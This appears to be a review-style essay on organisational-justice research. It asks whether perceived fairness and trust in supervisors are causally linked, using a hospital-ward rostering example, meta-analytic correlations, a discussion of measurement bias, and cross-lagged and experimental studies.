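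The dilemma is worse when the authority has more power, so unfairness should then do more harm. *The role of authority power in explaining procedural fairness effects* supports this with field data and a laboratory experiment. Unfair procedures lowered trust most when the authority had a lot of power over people. Ben would mind Ruth's roster less if she had no say in his appraisal.

*Explaining the Justice-Performance Relationship* points out that trust has a different role in fairness heuristic theory than in social exchange theory. Ben's trust would reflect how deep his relationship with Ruth has become in social exchange theory, but how little he has to worry about in fairness heuristic theory. He could trust her in this second way without feeling that he owed her anything.

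### Trust that comes first

Lind also helped to develop the relational model, which reverses the order. He and Tom Tyler wanted to explain why people value voice even when it changes nothing. They proposed, in what they first called the group-value model, that people get part of their sense of worth from the groups they belong to. An authority represents the group, so people judge from how it treats them whether they are full members.

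Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, list three beliefs that make a procedure seem fair. The first is trust in benevolence, the belief that the authority considers people's needs and is trying to be fair. The other two are neutrality, the belief that the authority decides on the facts, and status recognition, the feeling that it shows people the respect due to a full member of the group. People therefore judge fairness partly by trust, but this is trust in Ruth's motives, which Mayer and colleagues would call trustworthiness. The relational model explains less about whether Ben would let Ruth control his future.

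On this account, Ben's distrust began before the roster. Ruth forgot his name twice and never asked whether he had children to collect from school, and he concluded that he didn't matter much on the ward. He saw the roster as more of the same. Carla has worked with Ruth for ten years and thinks she looks after everyone. When she sees the same roster, she assumes that Ana has a sick parent or is training in the mornings. Managers' actions can often be interpreted in more than one way, and people interpret them according to what they already believe.

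Lind, Tyler and Huo tested the model in two studies. In the first, 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong recalled a recent dispute. In the second, American and Japanese students rated ways of settling an imaginary one. In both studies, having a say seemed to make people see a procedure as fairer mainly through its effect on the three beliefs. Trust in benevolence also correlated more strongly with fairness when a third party intervened than when the two sides settled the matter alone. The researchers had expected this, because a third party takes power away from the disputants and gives them reason to worry about its motives. If Ana and Ben divided the mornings between themselves, Ben's view of the result should depend less on whether he thought Ana was kind.

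The model also implies that treatment matters most to people who care about the group. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996), in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns*, surveyed members of ethnically based unions at a US public-sector organisation and analysed the answers of 221 employees who described a conflict with a supervisor of a different ethnic background. These employees rated their treatment (the three beliefs combined) and how favourable the outcome was. The table shows the weight of each rating in predicting three reactions, separately for employees who identified strongly and weakly with the organisation.

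| Reaction | Treatment, strong identification | Treatment, weak identification | Outcome, strong identification | Outcome, weak identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the decision | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Thinking the procedure fair | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Thinking the outcome fair | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

In every row, treatment has more weight among strong identifiers and the outcome has more weight among weak ones. In the row for accepting the decision, the difference in the weight of treatment could be due to chance. Only 29 per cent of the employees who received the survey answered it. The questions were also very similar. One item on treatment was how hard the supervisor tried "to do the right thing by you", and one on procedure was how fairly the supervisor treated you. The ratings of treatment and outcome, together with identification, explained 86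 per cent of the variance in the combined reactions, which is so high that some of the questions were probably measuring the same thing.

Critics have also questioned whether people value kindness and respect because they want to belong. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* reports a study of Salvadorans who judged their government and a procedure for people whose rights had been violated. Their beliefs about trust, neutrality and standing affected how fair the procedure seemed, partly because of what they expected to get from it. For example, Ben might want Ruth to like him only because people she likes get the mornings.

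In *Trust Primacy* (2013), Brian Holtz of Temple University extended the idea that trust comes first. He argued that some trust or distrust is always present before two people begin to deal with each other, because the brain judges trustworthiness automatically and very fast. Management scholars had usually held that fair treatment builds trust slowly. In Holtz's account, the first judgement affects how people see the fairness of later events, although fairness also affects trust in return. This can happen without any attachment to a group. Ben could have begun to distrust Ruth at his job interview, before he had any reason to care about the ward. Temple University's *A New Way of Understanding Trust and Perceived Justice in the Workplace* recommends that employers send clear signals of trustworthiness from the start.

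This conflicts less than it seems to with fairness heuristic theory, in which newcomers use fairness as a guide because they don't know whom to trust. Ben may form an impression of Ruth in a second and still feel so unsure of it that he looks for evidence in her first roster. The theories differ on how easily that evidence would change his mind.

Some evidence suggests that trust influences people's reactions without fully determining them. In five studies, Brockner, Bianchi and Van den Bos found that employees interpret how management treats them in light of how much they trust it. Those with high trust reacted especially badly only when the outcome was unfavourable and the procedure was unfair, while those with low trust reacted especially well only when the outcome was favourable and the procedure was fair. If Ben trusted Ruth, night shifts alone or her failure to consult him alone might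 do little harm, but the two together would hurt. In what seems to be a later version of this work, Bianchi, Brockner and Van den Bos found a limit to the effect. When people were treated differently from how they had expected, they reacted to the treatment itself.

### Exchange against social identity

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the largest direct comparison of exchange and identity in *Disentangling the Relational Approach to Organizational Justice*. They examined whether fair treatment changes what people do at work because employees return a benefit or because they come to see themselves as part of the group. They conducted a meta-analysis of 105 samples with 29,868 people and a diary study of 147 pairs of employees and supervisors, with 1,941 daily observations over three weeks.

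Researchers compare the two by calculating an indirect effect for each, which is the effect of fairness on the intermediate step multiplied by the effect of that step on behaviour. If fairness improved the exchange relationship by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of improvement raised performance by 0.2, the indirect effect through exchange would be 0.10. If the corresponding figures for identity were 0.4 and 0.1, its indirect effect would be 0.04, and exchange would account for more of fairness's effect on performance.

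Liao and colleagues found that whether exchange or identity matters more depends on the behaviour. Exchange accounted for more of the indirect effect on task performance. Identity, especially people's sense of themselves as connected to others, accounted for more of the indirect effect on counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or deliberate slowness. For citizenship behaviour, identity was more important in the meta-analysis, but exchange was more important in the diary study. One possible reason is that fair treatment can prompt a favour on the same day, whereas a sense of belonging takes longer to develop.

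So Ben might work less hard because he feels he owes Ruth nothing, and take supplies home because he doesn't feel part of the team. Both explanations can be true of the same person. But this comparison measured behaviour, not trust, so it doesn't settle why Ben distrusts Ruth.

The exchange and identity explanations may also be incomplete. Robert Folger, whose argument Cropanzano and colleagues discuss, objected that such theories make fairness a matter of self-interest, whether people want goods or status. He thought many people simply respect human dignity, and pointed to evidence that they object to the unfair treatment of strangers even when they have nothing to gain. For example, a nurse on another ward, whom Ruth will never manage, might think less of Ruth after hearing about the roster.

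### One opinion in two answers

The sceptical explanation is that much of the correlation comes from the questionnaires. It has no single founder, but some justice and trust researchers have raised parts of it. It starts from the fact that Ben answered every question himself, perhaps in ten minutes at the end of a night shift.

Fairness and trust scales may include some nearly identical questions. Colquitt and Rodell found 13 earlier studies of justice and trust that used established scales of positive expectations. These scales came from five sources, four of which included wording about fairness. If Ben thinks Ruth's roster is unfair and the trust scale includes a question about whether Ruth is fair, he will give low answers on both scales, and the correlation will partly reflect one opinion measured twice.

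Other influences can affect both ratings even when the wording is completely different. Ben may dislike Ruth for reasons unrelated to fairness and mark her down on everything. Some people tick high numbers on any form, and others avoid them. A bad night can make both the shifts and the boss look worse. Suppose that fairness and trust had no connection except through mood, and that mood correlated at 0.5 with each of them. They would then correlate with each other at

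$$0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

Mood would have to correlate at about 0.63 with both distributive justice and trust in the supervisor to produce the whole uncorrected correlation of 0.40 between them. It would then explain 40 per cent of the variance in each, which is a lot for mood alone. Sceptics have a stronger case if they combine mood with overlapping questions, general liking and habits of answering. They also need to show only that the true correlation is much smaller than the one found in surveys, not that it is zero.

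Mood can also be one way that fairness affects trust, rather than a source of error. Colquitt and colleagues designed their 2013 meta-analysis partly to test whether feelings help to explain the effects of fairness. If the roster put Ben in a bad mood and the mood lowered his trust, the roster did damage his trust. If he was in a bad mood because his bus was late, the correlation is misleading. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a single survey.

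### Where the explanations part

The explanations make different predictions about what would strengthen the link between Ben's two ratings and whether the shares or the procedure should matter more.

| Explanation | What comes first | When the link should be strongest | Shares or procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social exchange | Fair treatment | When Ruth was free to decide otherwise | Whatever goes beyond what she owes, so mostly procedure and respect |
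| Fairness heuristic | Fair treatment | When Ben is new and knows little about Ruth | Whichever he learns first and can interpret |
| Relational model | Belief about motives | When Ben identifies with the ward | Treatment if he identifies with the ward, shares if he doesn't |
| Trust primacy | Belief about motives, formed almost at once | When the roster is open to interpretation | No clear prediction |
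| Sceptical account | Neither | When he answers similar questions in one sitting | Whichever scale overlaps more with the trust questions |

Ruth's freedom to decide matters most in exchange theory. If hospital rules forced her to rotate the mornings, Ben would owe her nothing for it. He would still be safe from favouritism, so fairness heuristic theory gives less reason to expect his trust to depend on whether she chose to rotate them. Timing should matter most if people use fairness as a shortcut, because the same bad roster should reduce Ben's trust in her more in his second week than in his third year. In exchange theory, favours accumulate, and an early one has no special importance.

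Identification doesn't separate the theories as neatly as the table suggests. Lind, Kray and Thompson (2001), in *Primacy Effects in Justice Judgments*, ran an experiment with three work periods in which a supervisor sometimes refused to let participants explain themselves. An early refusal affected their judgements of fairness more than a late one, as fairness heuristic theory implies. But this happened only among participants the experimenters had encouraged to identify with their work group, as one would expect if the relational model is also right.

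The explanations differ most on what causes what. Suppose Ben learns that Ruth has been arguing with the hospital for months to get him better shifts, but his shifts stay the same. According to the relational model and trust primacy, he should now think the roster is fairer. Suppose instead that Ruth starts rotating the mornings and Ben learns nothing new about her motives. According to exchange theory and fairness heuristic theory, he should begin to trust her more. Both could happen, and Colquitt and Rodell thought it likely that fairness and trustworthiness influence each other. If the sceptics are right, both changes should be smaller than the survey correlations imply, and the correlation should shrink when researchers remove the overlapping questions or ask about fairness and trust months apart.

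## How much of the link comes from the way it is measured

Colquitt and Rodell's survey of 202 employees allows two checks on whether the link between fairness and trust comes from the way it is measured, because the survey's trust scale doesn't mention fairness and the same people answered it twice. Fairness and trust are still correlated in both checks, but other evidence suggests that the pooled figures are too high, especially for procedural justice.

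### Fairness questions in trust scales

Of the 13 earlier studies that Colquitt and Rodell list, 11 used a trust scale with at least one question about fairness. Six of those 11, including Konovsky and Pugh's hospital study, used a scale with only three questions, one of which is about trust in the supervisor's "general fairness".

Trust and justice questionnaires share more than the word "fair". Only one of the seven statements in John Gabarro and Anthony Athos's 1976 trust scale mentions trust, and several of the others closely resemble questions in Colquitt's justice questionnaire.

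| Justice question | Statement in the trust scale |
|---|---|
| "Are those procedures applied consistently?" | My supervisor will treat me "in a consistent and predictable fashion" |
| "Has your supervisor been candid when communicating with you?" | "My supervisor is open and upfront with me" |
| "Do those procedures uphold ethical and moral standards?" | "I believe my supervisor has high integrity" |
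| "Do those outcomes reflect what you have contributed to your work?" | No close match |

How much one such question matters depends on the length of the scale. If a trust scale has $k$ questions, its total score correlates with a fairness score at

$$r = \frac{\sum r_i}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\bar{r}}}$$

where $r_i$ is the correlation between fairness and question $i$, and $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation among the trust questions. Suppose that $\bar{r}$ is 0.5, that ordinary trust questions correlate with fairness at 0.3, and that a question about fairness correlates with it at 0.7. Two ordinary questions give a correlation of 0.35, and adding the fairness question raises it to 0.53. In a scale of twelve questions, one fairness question raises the correlation only from 0.41 to 0.45.

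This problem mostly doesn't affect distributive justice, because none of the five trust scales in the 13 studies includes a question about whether rewards match the work. Colquitt and Rodell's results also suggest that fairness wording doesn't create the link. Within each of their two surveys, distributive justice correlated with trust at 0.43 and 0.54, and procedural justice at 0.65 and 0.72. The pooled correlations with trust in the supervisor, before correction, are 0.40 for distributive justice and 0.56 for procedural justice. One sample of 202 people gives only a rough estimate (the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.43 runs from about 0.31 to 0.54), but these results don't suggest that the link disappears without the fairness questions.

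Colquitt and Rodell also dropped two questions about justice and fairness from their integrity scale, and their conclusions did not change. This offers limited reassurance about the link with trust, because the trust scale had no such questions and so stayed the same.

### Trust and its near relatives

Even without shared wording, trust scales may measure something broader than trust. In the 2013 review by Colquitt and colleagues, trust in the supervisor correlates at 0.90 with leader–member exchange, so the two share 81 per cent of their variance, though this estimate comes from only 453 people. Trust in the organisation correlates at 0.79 with perceived organisational support, which is how much employees think their employer values their work and cares about their well-being. This estimate is better supported because it comes from four samples and 2,926 people.

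Colquitt and colleagues considered treating trust, commitment, support and leader–member exchange as separate steps between fairness and behaviour, but the measures overlapped too much for the calculation to work. They combined the four into one factor, which they called social exchange quality. Using trust alone, or any of the other three alone, gave practically the same results. A high trust score in this literature may therefore indicate little more than a good relationship between the employee and the boss.

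Employees do distinguish their boss from the company, however. Trust in the supervisor correlates at only 0.48 with perceived organisational support, so the scales measure more than general contentment at work.

Colquitt and Rodell checked whether their concepts were separate using factor analysis, which estimates how many distinct opinions underlie a set of answers. A model with eight factors (four kinds of justice, three kinds of trustworthiness, and trust) fitted well in both surveys. Its error of approximation was 0.05, about the level researchers regard as good. Merging trust with the three kinds of trustworthiness raised the error to at least 0.11. But none of the five alternative models they report merges trust with any kind of justice, which is the overlap sceptics worry about.

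After correction for unreliability, distributive justice correlated with trust at 0.48 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second, so the two are clearly distinct. Informational justice is harder to distinguish from trust, with corrected correlations of 0.80 and 0.85. Trust and integrity correlated even more strongly in the second survey, at 0.84 before correction and 0.99 after, although the corrected figure may be too high because alpha tends to understate reliability.

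Leader–member exchange also offers a rough way to estimate how much fairness wording adds to the pooled correlations. The usual scale includes questions such as whether the supervisor understands the employee's problems, but none about fairness. If it otherwise measures nearly the same thing as trust scales, leader–member exchange and trust should correlate about equally with justice.

| Justice dimension | Corrected correlation with trust in the supervisor | Corrected correlation with leader–member exchange |
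|---|---|---|
| Distributive | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Interpersonal | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Procedural | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Informational | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The gaps are large only for procedural and informational justice, the dimensions whose questions about consistency and candour also appear in trust scales. More of the trust studies asked about the supervisor's own procedures, but that doesn't explain the procedural gap, because among samples that did ask about them, the correlations are 0.69 with trust and 0.55 with leader–member exchange. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two columns come from different studies and the informational figure for leader–member exchange comes from just four samples.

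### One person at one sitting

Common method bias is distortion that can arise when researchers measure two things in the same way, for example by asking the same person about both in one questionnaire. Colquitt and colleagues acknowledge that it may have inflated some of their correlations, since many of the studies they combined collected their data this way.

Specialists disagree about how serious common method bias is. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), in *Common Method Bias*, call it bad, complex, widespread and hard to fix. *Method Variance in Organizational Research: Truth or Urban Legend?* (2006) argues that it is an oversimplification to think a shared method automatically inflates correlations. Spector, Rosen and colleagues (2019), in *A New Perspective on Method Variance*, take a middle position, in which influences that two scales share raise the correlation between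 them and influences that affect only one scale lower it.

Lance and colleagues (2010) give the most useful estimate of the size of the method effect in *Method Effects, Measurement Error, and Substantive Conclusions*. They reviewed studies that measured several characteristics, each by several methods, which let them separate the effect of the method from that of the characteristic. Method accounted for 18 per cent of the variance, less than previous reviews had suggested. They also found that random error lowers correlations by almost as much as a shared method raises them. If that were true here, the uncorrected correlation of 0.40 between distributive justice and trust in the supervisor would be about right, and the corrected 0.45 would be too high.

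Their estimate covers organisational research in general, though, and fairness and trust scales contain fairly little random error to offset the bias. The effect is easy to work out if one assumes that method has the same influence on both scales:

$$r = t\rho + m$$

Here $r$ is the observed correlation, $m$ is the share of variance due to method, $t$ is the share due to what the scale is meant to measure, and $\rho$ is the true correlation. The step from 0.40 to 0.45 implies that about 89 per cent of the variance in these scales is not random error. If method accounts for 18 of those 89 points, $t$ is 0.71 and the true correlation is (0.40 − 0.18) / 0.71, or 0.31. If method accounted for 25 points, the true correlation would be 0.23. Both estimates may be too low, because they assume the two scales share every method effect.

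The usual correction for unreliability can't remove this bias. A good mood, or a habit of ticking high numbers, raises all of a person's answers on a scale together, which makes the scale look more reliable. Suppose 18 per cent of the variance in each of two scales comes from the same method effect, and the scales share nothing else. They will correlate at 0.18, and the correction, which divides by 0.89, will raise this spurious correlation to 0.20.

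A better remedy is to ask about fairness and trust at different times. Colquitt and Rodell waited four months between their surveys. The table shows the average correlation between justice and trust when both were measured in the same survey and when each was measured in a different one.

| Justice dimension | Same survey | Four months apart |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Procedural | 0.69 | 0.54 |
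| Interpersonal | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Informational | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The correlations fell by 14 to 21 per cent. Passing moods can't explain all of this drop, because some supervisors will have become fairer or less fair between the surveys. Trust itself correlated at only 0.71 between them. Passing moods therefore account for at most about a fifth of the same-survey correlation in this sample. But the delay doesn't remove the effect of lasting influences, such as a cheerful temperament, a long-standing dislike of the boss or a habit of avoiding extreme answers. Brannick, Chan and colleagues (2010), in *What Is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?*, concluded that most remedies are of some use but that none prevents researchers from drawing faulty conclusions.

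### Mood and charm

Barsky and Kaplan (2007), in *If You Feel Bad, It's Unfair*, combined studies of how people's feelings relate to their judgements of fairness. They included passing moods and temperament, a lasting tendency to feel cheerful or upset. People with more positive feelings thought they were treated more fairly, and those with more negative feelings thought they were treated less fairly. The average correlations ranged in size from 0.09 to 0.43. In their 2013 review, Colquitt and colleagues put the correlation of distributive justice with positive mood at 0.39 and with negative mood at −0.37.

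These correlations are too small for mood to explain the whole link. If mood correlated at 0.43 with both distributive justice and trust, it would account for 0.18 (0.43 × 0.43) of the corrected correlation of 0.45 between them. Subtracting all of that may be too much, because unfair treatment itself puts people in a bad mood. This objection applies less to temperament, since an unfairly small bonus is unlikely to change someone's lasting disposition. Barsky and Kaplan found somewhat larger correlations for passing moods than for temperament, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the link could therefore come from cheerful people who rate everything highly.

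A supervisor's personality may have a similar effect. *Is adhering to justice rules enough?* argues that charismatic supervisors can seem fairer than others who follow the rules of justice equally well. If charisma also increases trust, ratings of fairness and trust will correlate for a reason unrelated to how the supervisor allocates resources. The argument concerns overall fairness, however, and charisma may have less effect on whether an employee thinks her pay reflects her work.

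### Missing studies

Journals can inflate an average by rejecting studies that find no link. Published and unpublished studies had similar results in the 2013 review, but the unpublished ones were conference papers, which had already been through one round of selection. The review also doesn't include studies that nobody wrote up.

There is also little reason for such studies to be missing. The samples behind the correlation between distributive justice and trust in the supervisor averaged 272 people. At that size, any correlation above about 0.12 is statistically significant. Even if the true correlation in a workplace were 0.26, near the bottom of the credibility interval, a study of 272 people would almost always find a significant result. Publication bias is therefore probably a minor problem. But unpublished studies use much the same questionnaires as published ones, so agreement between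 the two does not rule out an effect of overlapping questions or common method bias.

### What remains of the link

Subtracting each of these effects in turn would count some of them twice, because mood and answering habits are part of common method bias. The table therefore deducts method effects only once, using the figure of 18 per cent from Lance and colleagues. It then repeats the calculation with leader–member exchange in place of trust, to reduce the overlap in wording.

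| Estimate | Distributive justice | Procedural justice |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation with trust in the supervisor, corrected for unreliability | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Pooled correlation, uncorrected | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| After allowing for both method and unreliability | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| The same, with leader–member exchange in place of trust | 0.27 | 0.37 |

A reasonable guess is that the true correlation between distributive justice and trust is about 0.3, or about two-thirds of the corrected figure of 0.45. At 0.31, about 300 of the 500 employees with above-median fairness ratings would also be above the median on trust, compared with 324 at 0.45 and 250 if there were no link. The true correlation for procedural justice is harder to estimate. It is still stronger than the one for distributive justice, but the difference may be only about half as large as in the pooled correlations.

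These estimates are rough, because the 18 per cent comes from other kinds of questionnaire and leader–member exchange is only a stand-in for trust. It is much safer to say that some link exists. To produce the whole uncorrected correlation between distributive justice and trust, the measurement method would have to account for 40 per cent of the variance in each scale, more than twice the share that Lance and colleagues found, and all of that variance would have to be shared between the two scales.

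## Whether fairness produces trust or trust produces perceived fairness

Perceived fairness and trust probably influence each other. Researchers have found effects in both directions in experiments and in repeated surveys of the same employees, although the survey results could have other explanations. The evidence on fair shares in particular is limited in both directions.

The pooled correlations can't show whether fairness produces trust or the reverse. The correlation of 0.45 between distributive justice and trust in the supervisor could arise because fair supervisors earn trust, because employees judge supervisors they trust to be fairer, or because cheerful employees rate everything highly. More surveys of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers therefore either follow the same people over time or change fairness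 or trust and measure the effect on the other.

### How a cross-lagged study works

A cause comes before its effect, so it helps to ask the same people about fairness and trust on at least two occasions. In a cross-lagged analysis, researchers predict each later rating from both of the earlier ones:

$$T_2 = a\,T_1 + b\,F_1 + e_T \qquad\qquad F_2 = c\,F_1 + d\,T_1 + e_F$$

Here $T$ is trust and $F$ is perceived fairness, both in standard deviations, and the subscripts number the surveys. $e_T$ and $e_F$ are what the earlier ratings don't explain. The coefficients $a$ and $c$ measure how stable each rating is. The important ones are $b$ and $d$. If two employees trusted their boss equally in the first survey but one felt more fairly treated, $b$ is how much more that employee is likely to trust the boss in the second. Likewise, $d$ measures how much earlier trust adds to later fairness ratings.

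With only two predictors, $b$ depends on three correlations:

$$b = \frac{r_{F_1T_2} - r_{T_1T_2}\, r_{F_1T_1}}{1 - r_{F_1T_1}^2}$$

The survey by Colquitt and Rodell supplies all three correlations. Distributive justice and trust correlated at 0.43 in the first round. Trust four months later correlated at 0.71 with first-round trust and at 0.46 with first-round distributive justice. So $b$ is (0.46 − 0.71 × 0.43) / (1 − 0.43²), or 0.19. The table gives the results for all four dimensions, in both directions.

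| Justice dimension | Earlier fairness on later trust | Earlier trust on later fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Procedural | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Interpersonal | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Informational | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.10 to 0.13, so chance could explain the gap between the two columns in any row. Correcting for the unreliability of the questionnaires also shrinks the gap for distributive justice, to 0.13 versus 0.09. This simple analysis therefore gives no reason to prefer either direction.

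### Colquitt and Rodell's own analysis

Colquitt and Rodell controlled for much more in their own analysis. They wrote to 830 alumni of a large university in the south-eastern United States, but 169 of the letters were undeliverable. Of the remaining 661 people, 256 answered the first survey and 202 fully completed both surveys. Respondents were 44 years old on average and had worked for their employer for 11 years. The surveys were four months apart to give employees time to see some of their supervisors' decisions and then work out how far to rely on those supervisors. The researchers also varied the order of the questions so that the same scale didn't always come first.

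They predicted later trust from earlier trust, the four kinds of justice, and three kinds of trustworthiness: the supervisor's ability, benevolence and integrity. They also predicted each later justice rating from its earlier level and the three kinds of trustworthiness, and each later trustworthiness rating from its earlier level and the four kinds of justice. They didn't test whether earlier trust affects later fairness, because the relational model concerns beliefs about the supervisor's motives, not trust in the sense of willingness to be vulnerable.

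The table shows the main coefficients, with an asterisk for those that were statistically significant.

| Justice dimension | Its effect on later trust | Its effect on later benevolence | Its effect on later integrity | Effect of earlier integrity on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.30* |
| Procedural | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.15* | 0.25* |
| Interpersonal | −0.05 | 0.12* | 0.14* | 0.25* |
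| Informational | 0.18* | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23* |

Informational justice was the only kind of fairness that predicted later trust. Colquitt and Rodell suggest that employees who hear the real reasons for decisions feel like insiders, which creates an emotional tie that goes beyond their opinion of the supervisor's character. Earlier benevolence (0.19) and integrity (0.21) also predicted later trust. Fairness and trustworthiness seemed to influence each other, because integrity predicted all four kinds of justice, while procedural and interpersonal justice predicted integrity.

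Fair shares may matter to trust more than the coefficient of 0.04 for distributive justice suggests. That coefficient comes from comparing employees who already held the same opinion of the supervisor's honesty, kindness, competence, procedures, manners and explanations. Over 11 years in a job, fair shares may have had most of their effect on those opinions before the first survey. The 0.19 from the simpler calculation is likely too high, because that calculation holds only earlier trust constant and so includes the effect of the good explanations that often accompany fair shares. The real effect is probably somewhere between the two.

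The 0.30 for the effect of perceived integrity on distributive justice is the largest effect of one rating on another in the study, but it is misleading on its own. The coefficients for ability and benevolence are −0.15 and −0.07, and a supervisor who scores high on one of the three qualities usually scores high on the others. For a supervisor who is one standard deviation higher on all three, the expected rise in distributive justice is only 0.08, compared with 0.28 for procedural justice, 0.20 for interpersonal justice and 0.33 for informational justice. A good general opinion of the supervisor thus seems to affect how employees see procedures and explanations, but to have little effect on how they see their pay, perhaps because a payslip leaves less room for interpretation.

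Considered alone, integrity and distributive justice predict each other about equally, at 0.15 and 0.14. The lopsided result in the published table therefore depends on which other ratings the researchers held constant.

### Small samples and lasting differences

Colquitt and Rodell used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant. Some of their results are close to the significance threshold. For example, the effect of interpersonal justice on benevolence (0.12) is significant, but the effect of informational justice on integrity (0.13) is not. They also counted the negative effect of ability on distributive justice as significant, although they had expected able supervisors to judge employees' contributions more accurately. A one-tailed test is hard to justify for an effect in an unexpected direction. To explain this effect, they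 suggest that able managers may give more unequal rewards, that employees may expect more of them, or that employees may resent their high salaries.

However, the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 31 effects of one rating on another in the analysis, 11 were significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two.

Lasting differences between people are a more serious problem. Suppose every employee has a fixed tendency to give high or low ratings, which accounts for half the variance in both fairness and trust. The rest is random and changes from one survey to the next, and neither rating affects the other. All the correlations, within and between surveys, are then 0.5, and the cross-lagged formula gives

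$$b = d = \frac{0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.5^2} = 0.33$$

This is larger than any effect of one rating on another in Colquitt and Rodell's results, and it appears in both directions even though neither causes the other. It appears because a single trust rating is an imperfect measure of someone's usual level of trust, so the fairness rating adds information about that level. Colquitt and Rodell's additional ratings would also reflect that level to some extent, which should make the false effect smaller in their analysis, but two surveys aren't enough to remove it. With three or more, researchers can estimate each person's usual level and then test whether an employee who feels more fairly treated than usual goes on to trust the boss more than usual.

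### Repeated surveys since 2011

Kaltiainen, Lipponen and Holtz (2017), in *Dynamic Interplay Between Merger Process Justice and Cognitive Trust in Top Management*, surveyed 622 employees about a month before the City of Helsinki merged its social services and health care departments, then one and two years after the merger. The employees rated how fairly top management was handling the merger and whether top management was competent and reliable. The researchers call the competence and reliability ratings cognitive trust, but Mayer and colleagues would call most of them ratings of ability.

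In the first year, fairness and trust each predicted later ratings of the other. In the second year, only earlier trust had a significant effect. In response to criticism of cross-lagged models, Kaltiainen (2018) reanalysed the data in *Dynamics of Trust, Fairness, Cognitive Appraisals, and Work Engagement in Organizational Changes*, using changes in each rating as the outcomes, and found nearly the same results.

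| Period | Earlier fairness on change in trust | Earlier trust on change in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Second year | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.30 |

This is only weak evidence that trust matters more. In the original analysis, the two directions did not differ significantly in either year, although the second year came close (p = 0.07). The reanalysis may also provide little information about lasting differences between people. If researchers hold the starting level of trust constant, predicting its change is nearly the same calculation as predicting its later level.

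The Helsinki results apply to the fairness of procedures and treatment, not of allocation. The researchers left out distributive justice because employees could not know before the merger what they would gain or lose. They did control for how favourable employees later found the changes to their own work, so the results don't merely reflect employees who liked those changes rating everything else highly.

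Martin and Zyphur (2021), in *Justice and Inclusion Mutually Cause Each Other*, handled lasting differences between students better, though they measured inclusion instead of trust. They surveyed 235 biomedical engineering students in 38 project teams every Thursday for five weeks. The students rated how fairly teammates treated each other, including how fairly they shared the work, and whether the team cared about them and treated them as insiders. Martin and Zyphur separated each student's usual ratings from unexpected ups and downs. An unexpected rise in either fairness or inclusion led to a rise in the other. Both effects faded, so a single unfair week was unlikely to start a downward spiral.

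A student may feel included in a team and still not rely on a teammate to finish the report, so inclusion isn't the same as trust. But it is close to the sense of full membership that matters in the relational model, and the results show that a two-way link can remain after researchers account for lasting differences between people.

Fair treatment may also build more trust when employees approve of the motive behind it. A supervisor might divide work fairly out of a sense of justice, to keep up an image as a fair boss, to get employees to comply, or because of a good mood. Matta and colleagues argue that employees respond to the motive they see as well as to the treatment. If so, employees' beliefs about a supervisor affect both how fair an action seems and how much they trust the supervisor afterward.

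### Experiments on first impressions

Brian Holtz, who proposed trust primacy, tested it by changing people's first impressions while keeping the treatment the same. *From First Impression to Fairness Perception* (Holtz, 2015) reports three studies, all of which used photographs of faces. Some features, such as high inner eyebrows and prominent cheekbones, make a face look more trustworthy.

Fradera (2015), in *A face that could get away with anything*, describes a study in which 609 people with work experience read about an imaginary company whose chief executive cut everyone's pay by 15 per cent, including his own, to avoid other cutbacks. Participants trusted him more, and thought the pay cut fairer, if his biography included a photograph of a trustworthy-looking face. They were also less likely to believe that he could have found a fairer solution. A second study gave similar results.

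The third study is the most useful for questions about allocation because it involved real money. Temple University's *Fox researcher finds first impressions may have lasting impact* (2015) reports that students at the university wrote a business memo for a bonus of up to $6. They first saw a fake LinkedIn profile, with either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy face, of the MBA student who would supposedly judge the memo. Two days later, every participant got a written evaluation and a $3 bonus. Those who had seen the trustworthy face thought the MBA student had treated them more fairly.

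Because students were randomly assigned to faces, the results can't be due to cheerful students giving high ratings. They are good evidence that an impression of someone's trustworthiness can change how fair the same treatment seems. But trust itself may not have been responsible. Trustworthy-looking faces tend to have upturned mouths, so participants may simply have liked a friendlier face. Holtz's analysis suggests that the faces affected perceived fairness through trust, but he measured trust without varying it separately from liking.

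Holtz also used ambiguous outcomes. Three dollars out of six is neither generous nor insulting, and a pay cut that includes the boss can look like solidarity or bad management. A trustworthy face would probably help less if the MBA student had made a clearly unfair award, such as 10 cents for a good memo.

Perceived fairness may also depend on how much the supervisor trusts the employee. Baer, Frank and colleagues found support for their proposal that supervisors seem fairer when they give employees as much trust as the employees want, even if that is very little. For instance, an employee who wants a quiet week may feel unfairly treated when the supervisor trusts her with an important client. Most surveys on fairness and trust measure only employees' trust in the supervisor, so they can't detect this effect.

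### Experiments on fair treatment

To test whether fairness produces trust, an experiment should change how fairly people are treated and then measure trust. In their grant committee experiment, van den Bos, Wilke and Lind instead manipulated what participants knew about the committee's trustworthiness and then measured satisfaction.

Colquitt and Rodell also point out that the experimenters described trustworthiness only in general terms. A participant might suspect a committee of being corrupt or of being unable to understand the applications, and a fair procedure would be better evidence against corruption than against incompetence. The participants who knew nothing about the committee would also need to rate its trustworthiness to show that fairness had changed how trustworthy it seemed.

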